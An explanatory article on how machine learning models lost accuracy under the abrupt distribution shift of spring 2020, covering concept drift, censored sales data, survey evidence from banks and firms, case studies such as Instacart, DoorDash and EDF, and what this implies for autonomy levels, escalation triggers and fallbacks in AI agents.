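# What the machine learning failures of 2020 teach about autonomy for AI agents

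## How automated decisions depend on a stable world

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. A developer gives a program a large record of past cases, and the program fits a mathematical function, called a model, that links what was known about each case to its outcome. Companies use these models to make huge numbers of routine decisions, such as how much stock to order, which card payments to decline and whom to offer a loan. *The Silent Problem* (Bennett, Balusu and colleagues, 2022) points out that the method assumes what happened in the past is likely to happen again. The COVID-19 pandemic broke that assumption within weeks in spring 2020, and many models stopped working properly, as the World Economic Forum (2020) noted that May. The episode matters again because of AI agents, which plan and take actions towards a goal over several steps and today are usually built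 on a large language model.

### From input to label

Suppose a grocer's shop uses a program to reorder flour. The supplier's van calls every third morning, and on the evening before each visit the program decides whether to order a case of 20 bags. In Fab Flour's *Availability of flour in shops*, the millers' trade association says that British households normally bought about two million 1.5 kg bags a week, or one bag per household every 14 weeks. At that rate, a shop that serves 560 households would sell about 40 bags a week.

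The program begins with an input x, which consists of the number of bags on the shelf, the number sold in the past week, the day, and whether a holiday is near. From x the model computes a score s(x), the estimated probability that customers will want more flour in the next three days than the shelf now holds. The program acts when the score is above a decision threshold, which depends on the costs of the possible mistakes. If an empty shelf costs the shop four times as much as an unneeded case, ordering has the lower expected cost when 4s is greater than 1 − s, or when s is above 0.2.

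One evening the shelf holds 30 bags, the shop has sold 40 in the past week and no holiday is near. Ordinary demand over three days is about 17 bags, so the score is low, say 0.05, and the program orders nothing. Three days later customers have bought 16 bags. The label, written y, is 1 if demand exceeded the stock and 0 if it did not, so here y is 0. The developer will fit the next version of the model to records that include this pair (x, y).

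Feedback delay is the time between making a decision and learning whether it was right. It is three days for a decision about flour but can be many months for a loan, because a borrower needs time to fall behind on payments. If the system is making a mistake, it will keep making it until the outcomes arrive. A payment system that decides 1,000 cases a minute and waits 30 days for its first outcomes will make about 43 million decisions before they arrive.

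### How the data can change

The records behind a model have a distribution, meaning how often each combination of input and outcome occurs. It splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x)

P(x) is how often each input occurs. P(y|x), which s(x) estimates, is the probability of an outcome given the input. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

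In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. Before Christmas, the flour program may face more evenings with a half-empty shelf and brisk sales, but each such evening carries the same risk as in earlier Decembers. On a larger scale, online purchases rose from 11.8% of US retail sales in the first quarter of 2020 to 16.1% in the second, as much growth as in the previous five years combined, according to Axios' *A quantum leap for e-commerce* (2020). A model that screens purchases for fraud therefore had to screen more orders of a familiar kind. This was pure covariate shift only if an online order with given details remained as likely to be fraudulent as before.

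Under that condition, the damage can be small. If a model errs on 1% of purchases in shops and 3% of purchases online, the change in the mix raises its overall error rate only from 1.24% to 1.32%. A larger shift towards cases that a model handles badly would do more harm.

In concept drift, P(y|x) changes, so the same input now calls for a different label. Bennett and colleagues mention image recognition models at the photo agency Getty Images that began to perform poorly on the concepts of "work" and "home" once pictures of people working showed them among children and toys. Familiar kinds of images now needed new labels.

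The meaning of employment status may have changed in a similar way, with more money at stake. *Commissioner's Statement on the Employment Situation News Release* (Beach, 2020) reported that the United States had 23.1 million unemployed people in April 2020, of whom 18.1 million were on temporary layoff. Its figures imply that the share of unemployed people on temporary layoff rose from about a quarter in March to 78% in April. A lender's model trained on how unemployed borrowers had repaid in the past was now scoring applications from a very different group of unemployed people. This is a reason to expect concept drift, but the figures do not measure repayment, so they cannot be used to estimate its size.

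*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) calls concept drift, a change in P(y|x), perhaps the hardest kind of shift to adapt to, because P(y|x) is what a predictive model tries to estimate. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a survey, uses the term more broadly for any change in P(x, y), including covariate shift. The narrower meaning is more useful for 2020, since covariate shift and a change in P(y|x) need different repairs.

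### Spring 2020 as a regime change

The speed, duration and breadth of a change matter as well. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) defines a drift as abrupt when the move from one stable distribution to the next takes no longer than a short limit, which depends on the application. A stock market crash is abrupt, unlike the slide into a recession. The paper also describes the "blip", a change that soon reverses, such as an online shop's sales on Cyber Monday, and distinguishes drift that affects some inputs from drift that affects all of them. A regime change is an abrupt and lasting distribution shift that affects many cases at once.

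March and April 2020 fit that description. According to AFP's *Coronavirus*, 500 million people were under orders or advice to stay at home on 18 March, three billion a week later, and 4.5 billion, about 58% of the world's population, by 17 April. People stocked up first. Dutch supermarket turnover was 25% higher in the third week of March than a year earlier, with flour among the goods that rose most, according to Statistics Netherlands' *COVID-19 impact on supply chains*. Then many shops closed. British restrictions began on 23 March, and retail sales volume fell 18.1% in April, the largest monthly fall on record, according to the Office for National Statistics. Clothing sales halved that month, according to Retail Gazette's *Retail sales in April fell a record 18.1%* (2020). US employers shed 20.5 million jobs in April, and unemployment rose by 10.3 percentage points to 14.7%, the largest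 monthly change since the series began in 1948.

Nobody could tell at the time which of these changes would last. Early estimates in Haver Analytics' *U.S. Retail and Food Service Sales Post Record Decline* show that sales at US food shops rose 26.9% from February to March, then fell 13.1% in April, when they were still 12% above the year before. Brief stockpiling had coincided with a longer move towards eating at home. Webb and colleagues warn that a model that adjusts to a temporary change loses accuracy unless someone restores the old version once the change has passed.

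The regime change would have affected the flour program in stages. British grocery sales of flour in the four weeks to 22 March were 92% above the previous year's, according to figures from the analysts Kantar in the BBC's *Coronavirus*. At that rate the shop with 560 households needs 77 bags a week, or 33 in three days. On the first evening of the rush, the input can look just as it did before, with 30 bags on the shelf and 40 sold in the past week, but 30 bags will probably no longer last, which is concept drift. The score is still 0.05, so the program orders nothing. A week later, recent sales are higher than any in the records, so P(x) has shifted too. Once the shelf is empty, the till registers no flour sales, however many customers came for it, so a model fitted to those sales will underestimate demand.

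Even a perfect forecast would not have solved the shop's problem, because British mills had plenty of flour but could not pack small bags fast enough. With packing lines at full capacity, they produced only enough for 15% of households to buy a bag each week. The reorder program works only if orders bring deliveries, and the link between the two had also changed.

### Why tests on past data gave no warning

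Before using a model, developers usually test it on held-out data, past cases that they kept out of training. This guards against a model that has only memorised its examples. The test estimates the model's average error on cases from the same distribution as the held-out data, so the estimate applies to new cases only if they come from that distribution too.

*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes an extreme case in which the distribution of inputs, P(x), stays the same but every label flips, so that the new probability of y given x is one minus the old. A model that was right on 95% of the held-out cases is now right on 5%. Neither the test score nor the incoming inputs can reveal the flip, because both are the same with or without it. The textbook concludes that nobody can learn a robust classifier without some assumption about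 how the new data relate to the old. The same reasoning applies to less extreme changes, such as the one in flour demand. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) adds that coping with a changed relation between inputs and labels requires a further phase of learning, possibly from new labelled examples. Those examples arrive only after the feedback delay.

Covariate shift is more forgiving. A developer can give each old case the weight

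w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

and train the model again, so that inputs which have become common count for more. Estimating the weights takes new inputs but no new outcomes, so there is no need to wait for labels. The method fails where P_old(x) is zero. A shop that has never sold 77 bags of flour in a week has no such week to weight.

Records from an earlier crisis would help a model, at least in a crisis of the same kind, but many models had none. Kahn (2020) observed in *This is not a drill* that most AI-based trading algorithms were less than five years old in March 2020, and that their training data might not have included even the 2008 financial crisis.

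A model's confidence is no better as a warning. A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For the flour model, this means that demand exceeds the stock on one in twenty of the evenings it scores 0.05. Developers also measure calibration on past data, so the result holds for the old P(y|x). In the first days of the rush, demand might exceed the stock on more than half of the evenings scored 0.05, and the score would still indicate a low risk.

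### Autonomy, escalation and fallback

The harm a wrong score does depends on what happens between the score and the action. Autonomy is the range of actions a system may take without a person's approval. Engineers have graded it for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea work. Four levels are enough to compare the flour program with an AI agent that a shop might put in charge of its whole baking aisle.

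| Degree of autonomy | Flour reorder model | AI agent for the baking aisle |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Suggests an order; the manager places it | Drafts a plan for suppliers and prices; the manager carries it out |
| Act after approval | Prepares the order and waits for the manager's consent | Prepares each order, email or price change and waits |
| Act and report | Places the order and lists it in a daily summary | Carries out its plan and keeps a log that the manager reads |
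| Act alone | Places orders with no routine review | Pursues the goal with no routine review |

A reorder model typically belongs in the lower half of the table, since its purpose is to save the manager's time. It acts without approval, but it can take only one narrow action. The agent can do far more things, so its owner has more reason to keep it in the upper half. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that the degree of autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the system is. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task.

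A system can have more autonomy in some cases than in others. An escalation trigger is a condition that makes a system stop or hand a decision to a person. In the five-level scale of Feng and colleagues, an agent at the second-highest level works alone until it reaches a failure it cannot get past, needs a password it does not have, or is about to take a consequential action. They concede that it may be difficult to identify consequential actions reliably. The shop could set a simpler trigger, such as requiring the manager to confirm any order above 60 bags. A developer can also let the agent decide when to return control to a human, as at one level of the scale in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025).

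A trigger that depends on the model's own score can fail under concept drift. On the first evening of the rush, the score is 0.05, far from borderline, so the program would not call the manager. The order limit would not help either, because the program's mistake that evening is to order nothing. A trigger that compared each day's sales with the usual range would be more likely to catch the problem.

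Once a trigger fires, the business needs a fallback, which is a simpler or more cautious procedure to use when the model is not trusted. Jay Schuren, a data scientist at the software company DataRobot, recommended in Kahn's article that businesses keep two types of model, an economical but fragile one for normal conditions and a less efficient one that is harder to break. Spare models cost money, and Bennett and colleagues advise weighing that cost against the probability and impact of a failure. For the shop, a fallback might be the manager's judgement or a standing order of one case per van. The standing order also assumes ordinary demand. A case of 20 bags covers the usual three-day demand of 17, but in late March 2020 it would have left the shop 13 bags short at every delivery.

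## How widespread the failures were

The flour shop is imaginary, but many real companies relied on models that had the same problem in spring 2020. Evidence on how many of those models failed comes mainly from surveys and interviews in which companies judged their own systems. The most informative is a Bank of England survey from August 2020, because it covered most of one industry and the Bank published its questions. About 35% of banks in the survey reported that the pandemic had hurt their models' performance. Surveys of other industries are vaguer, and several had no questions about models.

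### British banks in August 2020

The Bank of England sent its questions to banks and insurers through their supervisors, and replying was voluntary. Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, counted 32 replies, from 17 British banks, nine foreign banks with operations in the UK and six insurers. They left out the insurers because six were too few to represent their sector. The remaining 26 banks held around 88% of UK bank assets.

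One question was about the "issues (opportunities and challenges)" that the pandemic had caused for a bank's existing machine learning and data science applications. It listed ten areas, including model performance. Another was about how the bank's view of the importance of these methods for its future operations had changed. The table also includes answers about resources.

| Subject | Increase or positive effect | Decrease or negative effect | Neither |
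|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of existing models | 8% | about 35% | about 57% |
| Importance for future operations | about 50% | 0% | about 50% |
| Resources for existing applications | 16% | about 16% | about 68% |
| Resources for planned applications | 23% | 12% | about 65% |

The 8% comes from *How Has the Covid-19 Crisis Impacted the Use of Machine Learning* (Bholat, Thew and Gharbawi, 2021), a later article by the same team. Out of 26 banks, 35% is nine and 8% is two, so about 15 reported neither a positive nor a negative effect.

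Machine learning became more important to half of the banks even though a third of them saw it perform worse. The question about importance concerned the future, and banks had new uses in mind. Half said that the pandemic had a positive effect on their plans for customer engagement applications, when customers were flooding them with enquiries. About 35% had also become more willing to take risks with machine learning projects.

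The survey is much less informative about how bad the damage was. Banks could grade an effect only as small or large. Nobody measured losses, and Bholat and colleagues warn that the figures do not show how a bank's finances were affected. A bank with one slightly worse model and a bank whose models had all failed could both be among the nine. If each of the 26 banks ran 20 models and each of the nine had trouble with just one, fewer than 2% of all the models would have got worse.

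The survey also did not compare machine learning with the statistical methods it had replaced, so the 35% is no evidence that machine learning was more fragile. Bholat and colleagues think the likely cause of the decline was large movements in the economy, such as rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance, in which lenders let borrowers postpone payments. They add that traditional models also needed adjusting.

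Each of the 26 banks counts for almost four percentage points. In a random sample from a much larger population, nine out of 26 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 19% to 54%. This sample was not random, because banks decided for themselves whether to reply, but those that did held so much of the industry's assets that the missing banks matter little for the industry as a whole.

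The date is a bigger problem, at least for credit, because few borrowers who had taken out a loan in the spring would have had time to default by August, and payment holidays delayed the evidence further. Many loans also depended little on credit models. Under the government's Bounce Back Loan Scheme, which drew more than 1.6 million applications between March and October 2020, the state guaranteed the whole loan and lenders did not assess whether the borrower was creditworthy.

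### Other industries

McKinsey, a consultancy, covered more industries but published less about failures. Its *Global survey* (2020) ran online from 9 to 19 June 2020 and drew 2,395 responses, 1,151 of them from people whose organisations used AI in at least one business function. The failure rates in its report are for "high performers", companies that attributed at least a fifth of their 2019 earnings before interest and taxes to AI. Among respondents at these companies, 32% said models had misperformed in marketing and sales since the crisis began, 21% in product or service development and 19% in service operations. In this group, 81 people answered the question about investment. If as many answered the one about failures, 32% was about 26 people.

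Companies that used more AI were more likely to report misperforming models. This is partly to be expected, since they had more models that could go wrong, but they may also have been better at noticing failures. McKinsey found that 53% of respondents at high performers said their organisations tracked how their models performed, against 29% of other respondents. Companies that don't track their models can report fewer failures even if their models work no better.

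Surveys of retailers and logistics firms mostly asked about demand. CAPS Research's *Forecast Adjustments* reports that 42% of companies in a survey of chief purchasing officers at very large firms were changing their forecasts because demand was falling. A company should change its forecast when demand falls, so this figure is not a failure rate. In a survey of 587 supply chain executives by Reuters Events and the tracking technology company CalAmp, 51% of the shippers called the lack of clarity on consumer demand their biggest bottleneck, according to Supply Chain Dive. This shows that forecasting was hard, but not how well any particular method worked.

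In a survey of restaurant supply chains, about two-thirds of respondents said that COVID-19 had hurt forecast accuracy (National Restaurant Association, 2022). That is nearly twice the share of banks that reported worse models, but the two figures are not comparable because a restaurant chain's forecast may come from a spreadsheet or a manager's judgement rather than machine learning.

Software vendors had actual forecast errors to study. E2open (2021), a supply chain software company, found that weekly forecast error rose sharply at the onset of the pandemic. In September 2021 E2open announced that AI combined with real-time data had cut forecast error by 32% in its study of consumer goods. The first result fits the other evidence. The second suggests that some machine learning coped well, but it deserves little weight without an independent comparison because E2open sells such systems.

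### What practitioners told interviewers

Interviews give a better idea of what happened inside companies. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Data Science, Quarantined* draws on conversations with an unstated number of data science and analytics directors in the first months of the pandemic. Every analytics manager described an almost immediate move away from models that predict and optimise towards reports and charts of what was happening. This happened whether demand had collapsed, as for clothing, or soared, as for toilet paper.

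Companies put their machine learning demand models on hold and turned to simpler forecasts. One manager said the automated models "didn't handle eight weeks of zeros very well." Yet many companies left their automated models running to see how they adapted to the strange data.

The managers' unanimity doesn't show that every model failed, because a sensible manager may set a model aside before knowing whether it is wrong. The companies that MIT Sloan Management Review names include Ford, the clothing maker Hanesbrands and the analytics subsidiary of the supermarket group Kroger. All are large and employ data specialists. A small retailer that had bought its forecasting software from a vendor might have reacted differently, or not at all.

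*Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2023), a study from after the emergency, explains why some models stayed out of use. The researchers interviewed 42 practitioners between July 2022 and February 2023, 14 of them from one Montreal company, MoovAI. They later excluded six, for reasons such as a lack of relevant experience. The interviews opened with a general question about the main quality problems people had met with their data or models, and covered everything from data collection to maintenance.

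Practitioners in the study commonly dealt with drift by retraining their models automatically. Côté and colleagues, citing two of them, note that this may not work after a sudden change such as the pandemic, because the old data no longer apply and there are too few new data. One of the two knew the data had changed but could only wait for enough new data to train new models. Another practitioner pointed out that retraining can fail even with enough data, if the inputs that used to predict the outcome no longer do.

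Two out of 36 is not a failure rate, because the study was not about the pandemic and its standard questions did not mention it. The study does give a reason the damage could last. Automatic retraining works when the world changes slowly enough for new examples to keep up, but in spring 2020 it changed too fast.

### The claim that the pandemic broke AI

Readers of the news in 2020 could have concluded that AI had stopped working. *Our Weird Behavior During the Pandemic is Messing with AI Models* (Heaven, 2020), published by MIT Technology Review on 11 May, was an influential early report. Its most dramatic line, "automation is in tailspin", came from Pactera Edge, an AI consultancy. Rajeev Sharma, a vice president there, described three companies with problems. Bulk orders had disrupted the inventory system of a firm that supplied sauces to Indian retailers. Another company based investment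 advice on the mood of the news, and Sharma expected the gloomy coverage to skew its recommendations. The third, a streaming company, was having trouble with its recommendations after a rush of new subscribers.

Heaven was more careful than that line suggests, and wrote that the severity depended on whom one asked. Featurespace, which detects card fraud, had not seen its AI badly affected. Other companies said their systems still worked, but only just, with manual corrections when needed. But everyone quoted worked for a company that sold AI or related services, and the article did not name the three troubled firms or give any error rates.

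Some of this caution disappeared as the story spread. The Benton Institute's short summary, *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models*, still mentioned both the "tailspin" and the companies that were coping. The World Economic Forum wrote that COVID-19 was "playing havoc with AI systems", but it cited MIT Technology Review's report from the week before, so its article should not count as independent evidence.

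News coverage also overstated the Bank of England's result. The central bank's own summary, *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021), said that over a third of banks had reported a negative impact and repeated the warning that the survey did not measure its extent. Finextra, a financial technology news site, ran the story under a headline that bank models had been "hit hard".

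Other reports mixed up the failure of a model with the failure of a business. Gizmodo Australia described shortages and late deliveries at Amazon, where AI algorithms normally handle most of the logistics. Bad forecasting may have caused some of these problems, but a warehouse can also run out of toilet paper because suppliers cannot keep up, as happened with flour in Britain.

People can also make up for a model's mistakes. Pressman (2020), in *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior*, reported that sales of leggings and similar clothes at the online retailer Stitch Fix rose 350% in a quarter. The company's algorithms, which recommend clothes to the human stylists who choose what to send, had not caught up, so the stylists had to anticipate customers' tastes themselves. Customers might hardly have noticed that the algorithms were out of date.

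In the one survey that covered most of an industry, a large minority of banks reported some deterioration in performance, of unknown size. None thought that machine learning had become less important. These results do not fit the claim that the pandemic broke AI, taken literally. The interviews suggest that demand forecasting was probably affected more, but nobody has a comparable figure for it.

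Self-reports can overstate or understate the pandemic's effect on models. A bank might have blamed the pandemic for a model that was already getting worse, or played down a problem because the questionnaire came from its supervisor. More seriously, a company can report only the failures it knows about.

Failures can stay hidden, as one did in a hospital algorithm that identified the sickest cancer patients so that doctors could talk to them about end-of-life care. New America's *Algorithms Couldn't Predict How the Pandemic Would Affect Our Lives*, written by two people who worked at the hospital, reports that the algorithm was 30 percent less likely to identify such a patient correctly during the pandemic. When it missed someone, no alert appeared, so a doctor who relied on it had no prompt to start the conversation. A study that hospital staff published later revealed the decline. If a survey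 had asked about the algorithm in the summer of 2020, the hospital might well have answered honestly that it was working normally.

Nobody knows how many of the 15 banks that reported no change were in the same position. If just five were, the number with worse models would rise from nine to 14, a majority of the 26.

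## Demand forecasting and logistics

A few companies and researchers published detailed accounts of what happened to individual models in 2020. The best documented cases involve a grocery delivery service, a restaurant delivery service, the French electricity supplier and an airline. Their models lost accuracy quickly, and in most cases staff recovered much of it within weeks or months.

### From a forecast to an order, a price or a promise

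The longer a supplier takes to deliver, the larger an ordering error becomes. Suppose a clothing shop sells 40 shirts a week and its supplier takes six weeks to deliver, so the shop always has 240 shirts on order. If sales halve, as British clothing sales did in April 2020, the shop will receive 120 more shirts than it sells over the next six weeks, even if it corrects its forecast on the first day.

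A pricing model estimates how likely customers are to buy at each price, and the seller picks the price with the highest expected revenue. Suppose an airline's model estimates that 30% of customers will pay $20 to check an extra bag and 15% will pay $30. The expected revenue per customer is $6.00 at $20 and $4.50 at $30, so the airline charges $20. If the true shares have become 20% and 18%, the airline earns $4.00 per customer when it could have earned $5.40 by charging $30.

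*Retail Analytics in the New Normal* (Adulyasak, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) reports that shoppers paid unprecedented prices for hand sanitiser in the first wave of COVID-19, which a pricing model fitted to earlier data could not have predicted. It also notes that people went to supermarkets less often and bought more each time, so a model that plans promotions might attribute the bigger baskets to whatever promotion was running and recommend repeating it.

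Delivery companies use forecasts to decide what to promise customers. If a grocery service has a 98% chance of finding each item, independently of the others, it can complete 82% of ten-item orders. If the chance per item is 90%, it can complete only 35% of them. A fairly small error in forecasting single items can therefore leave most orders incomplete.

### Why sales records understate demand

A company needs new data to correct a bad forecast, but sales stop measuring demand once a product sells out. If a shop has 30 bags of flour and sells 22, demand was 22. If it sells all 30, statisticians call the sales record censored, because it shows only that demand was at least 30.

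*The Data Debt of Stockouts* (Chen, Jin and Qin, 2026) shows that one set of records can support opposite decisions. In its example, demand for an item on any day is either zero or one. The shop had stock on 40% of days, and demand was zero on half of those. On the other 60%, the shelf was empty, so demand went unrecorded. Demand may have been different on those days, because a manager may stock up when a busy day seems likely. Chen and colleagues let the odds of zero demand on unrecorded days be anything from 11 times lower to 11 times higher than on recorded days. The overall probability of zero demand could then be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75.

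Placing an order costs 0.30, an unsold item 0.20 and a missed sale 0.80. The expected costs are

order: 0.30 + 0.20p  don't order: 0.80(1 − p)

If p = 0.25, ordering costs less than not ordering (0.35 versus 0.60). If p = 0.75, ordering costs more (0.45 versus 0.20). The records are consistent with both values of p, and more records of the same kind would not show which is correct.

A forecasting program that ignores stockouts underestimates demand. *Approximate Bayesian Inference in Linear State Space Models for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (2017) demonstrates this on an item that was out of stock for part of its history. When the model treated the days without stock as days without demand, its forecast dropped to zero. When the researchers excluded those days, the forecast became appropriately uncertain over that period.

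Worse, a low forecast can produce the sales that seem to confirm it. Suppose demand between deliveries is 10, 20 or 30 bags with equal probability, and a shop always tops up its shelf to its average past sales. Starting from 20 bags, it sells 10, 20 or 20, an average of 16.7. With 16.7 on the shelf, average sales fall to 14.4, then 13.0, and eventually 10, half the true average demand. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) calls this kind of decline a spiral-down effect. In its simulation, a forecasting method that allowed for censoring lost fewer sales while holding less stock.

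Adulyasak and colleagues point out that the problem was acute in 2020 because retailers faced unprecedented levels of stockouts. They suggest using recent sales rates and a model of how people choose between products to estimate what customers would have bought if items had been in stock. Researchers are still working on the problem, and *FreshRetailNet-50K* (2025) offers a public dataset of fresh food sales that marks when items were out of stock.

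### Instacart in spring 2020

Instacart, a North American grocery delivery service, had a better record of shortages than a shop's till can provide. Its customers order through an app, and workers called shoppers collect the goods from ordinary supermarkets, marking each item as found or not found. When toilet paper has run out, the "not found" mark records that a customer wanted it, which a till would miss because it records only sales.

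These marks are the labels for a model that estimates the probability that a given item will be on the shelf of a given store. If the probability is low, the app suggests that the customer choose a replacement in advance. When customers stockpiled toilet paper, wipes, eggs and cheese, the model kept predicting that shoppers would find items that had gone. *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reports that the metric the company used to evaluate these predictions fell from 93% to 61%, starting in mid-March. The drop, which Instacart's machine learning director, Sharath Rao, called "a shock to the system", alerted the engineers.

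The engineers made three changes. They cut the model's training data from several weeks of shoppers' marks to ten days at most. They also recalculated the scores for hundreds of millions of items every hour instead of every three hours. Under the old schedule, an item that sold out just after an update could look available for almost three hours. Finally, they retuned the settings that govern how the model learns.

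By early June the metric stood at about 85%, so Instacart had regained three-quarters of the lost 32 points. The engineers' work may not account for all of the recovery. Panic buying had eased by then, which would have made availability easier to predict even for the old model, and Vanian does not separate the effects of the three changes. In the week before the article appeared, protests over the killing of George Floyd had closed some stores and changed shopping patterns again.

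### How much history to use

Rao described the shorter training period as a trade-off between the volume of data and its freshness. The simplest way to see the trade-off is to replace Instacart's model with a plain average. Suppose the true availability of an item drops overnight from 0.9 to 0.6, and the company estimates it by the share of "found" marks over the past n days. After t days, with t no greater than n, the expected estimate is

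0.6 + 0.3(1 − t/n)

| Days since the drop | 42-day average | 10-day average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 21 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 42 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Ten days after the drop, the long average has covered less than a quarter of the distance. But the short one is noisier. With five marks a day, it rests on 50 observations, against 210 for the long one. Once each window contains only data from after the drop, the standard error, which measures the typical size of random error, is

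√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.07  and  √(0.6 × 0.4 / 210) ≈ 0.03

With both kinds of error included, the 42-day average becomes the more accurate of the two on day 34. In this example, a company should therefore prefer the short window if it expects another abrupt change within a month, and the long window if it expects demand to stay steady.

Most products would get fewer than five marks a day. An item that shoppers look for once a week would have one or two marks in ten days, too few for an average of its own. Instacart later stopped relying on a single window. *How Instacart Modernized the Prediction of Real Time Availability* (2023) describes a model with a baseline from the past 7 to 180 days, a correction for trends over the past half day to 30 days, and a further adjustment for the latest reports. To find the baseline, the program starts with the most local and recent data and widens its search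 until it has enough. A week of marks from one store may be enough for bananas, while a rare product may need half a year of marks from the whole country.

DoorDash, which delivers restaurant meals, found that a longer history of data worked better. Its model predicts the number of orders in each region for every half hour, so that the company can attract enough drivers. Meals arrive late if the prediction is too low, and drivers wait around and earn less if it is too high. The company's models had learned that people tend to eat out between March and May, and the old demand model severely underpredicted orders once restrictions closed dining rooms. *Retraining Machine Learning Models in the Wake of COVID-19* (Cai, 2020) reports that the model then partly recovered without retraining.

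Cai, an intern at the company that summer, expected old data to hinder the model. He tried using less data from before the pandemic and, in a separate trial, less from its volatile first phase. Each change either made the model worse or barely affected it. Extending the training data from eight weeks to a full year improved it significantly. The retrained model also had better inputs, such as the day of the week instead of just the date. In a three-week test, its predictions fell within the company's target range 95% of the time, compared with 67% for the old model.

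The two companies' results are compatible. DoorDash's model takes recent demand as an input, including the number of orders some days earlier, so it can adjust to a new level of demand even if most of its training examples are old. It can then use the extra months to learn patterns that survived the pandemic, such as the rise in orders around dinner. Adulyasak and colleagues make a similar point about supermarkets, where people who buy hot dogs still buy buns. They recommend splitting the history into periods before, during and after the panic buying, then testing different mixtures. DoorDash also had months of pandemic data when it retrained, while Instacart had to act during the rush.

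### Changing the threshold instead of the model

Even a ten-day window takes days to fill with new data. Instacart later built a quicker adjustment that changes what customers see without changing the model. *How Instacart's Item Availability Evolved Over the Pandemic* (2023) explains the reasoning. The app offers an item only if its score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold gives customers a wider selection, but shoppers then fail to find more of what they order, while raising it hides items that are in stock.

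Suppose a model estimates the probability that shoppers will find each of a store's 3,000 items. It scores 1,000 items at 0.9, another 1,000 at 0.7 and the rest at 0.5, and in normal times these scores are right. With a threshold of 0.6, the app offers 2,000 items, and if customers order them equally often, shoppers find 80% of the items ordered. Then a rush lowers the true probabilities to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, but the scores stay the same. At the same threshold, shoppers now find only 65%. If the company raises the threshold to 0.8, they find 80% again, though customers can choose from only half as many items. The scores are still wrong, but the higher threshold reduces the harm while engineers collect data for retraining.

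The best threshold differs between products and places. Prescott's example in *Instacart's Item Availability Architecture* has three models, three product categories, four retailers, two regions and eight groups of users, which would require 576 separate thresholds. Instacart instead set one base threshold for each model and a fixed adjustment, up or down, for each category, retailer, region and user group, which reduces the 576 numbers to 20. During a shortage of baby formula, staff changed the adjustments for that category alone. The company later automated the changes with a program that monitors what customers see, what shoppers find and whether customers return.

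Prescott writes that order quality eventually returned to its pre-COVID-19 level, and credits both new models and the systems around them. His chart of completed orders has no scale, so readers cannot tell how much each contributed.

Hiding an item also reduces the data available to the model. If nobody can order the item, no shopper looks for it, so new evidence that it is back in stock has to come from another source, such as the retailer's inventory data.

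The method also works only if the scores still rank items in roughly the right order. In the example, items with higher scores were still more likely to be in stock after the rush began. If they had not been, no threshold would have helped. A model at one airline appears to have stopped ranking outcomes usefully in this way.

In *Distribution Shift in Airline Customer Behavior during COVID-19*, Garg, Shukla and colleagues (2021) studied models that a large international airline used to price extras sold alongside tickets. One model estimated the probability that a customer would buy. Its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen buyer a higher score than a randomly chosen non-buyer, fell from 75% in training to 50% in use. Random scores would also achieve 50%, so prices based on the model's scores would have been no better matched to customers than prices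 based on chance.

The developers had trained the model on data from March to December 2019 and tested it thoroughly by cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn for testing, but all of the data came from before the pandemic. Once the pandemic began, people booked closer to departure, travelled alone more often and bought more one-way tickets, which shifted the distribution of the model's inputs, P(x). The researchers also found concept drift, meaning that customers with the same details had become more or less likely to buy. They picked this model to illustrate the problem, so its collapse may not be typical of the airline's other models. They do not estimate the lost revenue.

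### Electricity demand in France

Electricity forecasting is a cleaner test than retail because meters record almost everything people use. Suppliers can store little electricity, so they need forecasts to plan production. The main French supplier, Électricité de France (EDF), relied on a model that adds up the effects of the calendar, the temperature and recent consumption. Its forecasts were usually off by about 1%. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) reports that the error was around 5% in the first weeks of the lockdown and that experts had to correct the forecasts by hand.

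The three EDF researchers compared ways to repair such a model. The table gives the average error as a percentage of actual consumption.

| Method | September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Gradual correction | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Gradual correction, restarted at lockdown | – | 2.79% | 1.59% |
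| Correction borrowed from Italy | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Weighted mixture of methods | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The gradual correction is a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate as observations arrive. For a single coefficient with a constant input of one, the rule is

new estimate = old estimate + P/(P + σ²) × forecast error

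P is the uncertainty about the coefficient and σ² is the noise in one observation. After years of stable data P is small, so the filter barely adjusted to the lockdown. If P is 0.01 and σ² is 1, for example, it corrects only about 1% of each error. The researchers then used their knowledge of when the break occurred to add a large amount to P on that date. With P at about 1, the filter corrects half of each error. This human input cut the error in the first month from 4.81% to 2.79%.

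Italy had locked down a week before France, and its data at first helped forecast French electricity consumption. On the first two days, a correction based on Italian data gave a typical error of 1,984 megawatts, compared with 3,005 for the standard model. Italian consumption later recovered faster than French consumption, and the correction then made the forecasts less accurate than they would have been without it.

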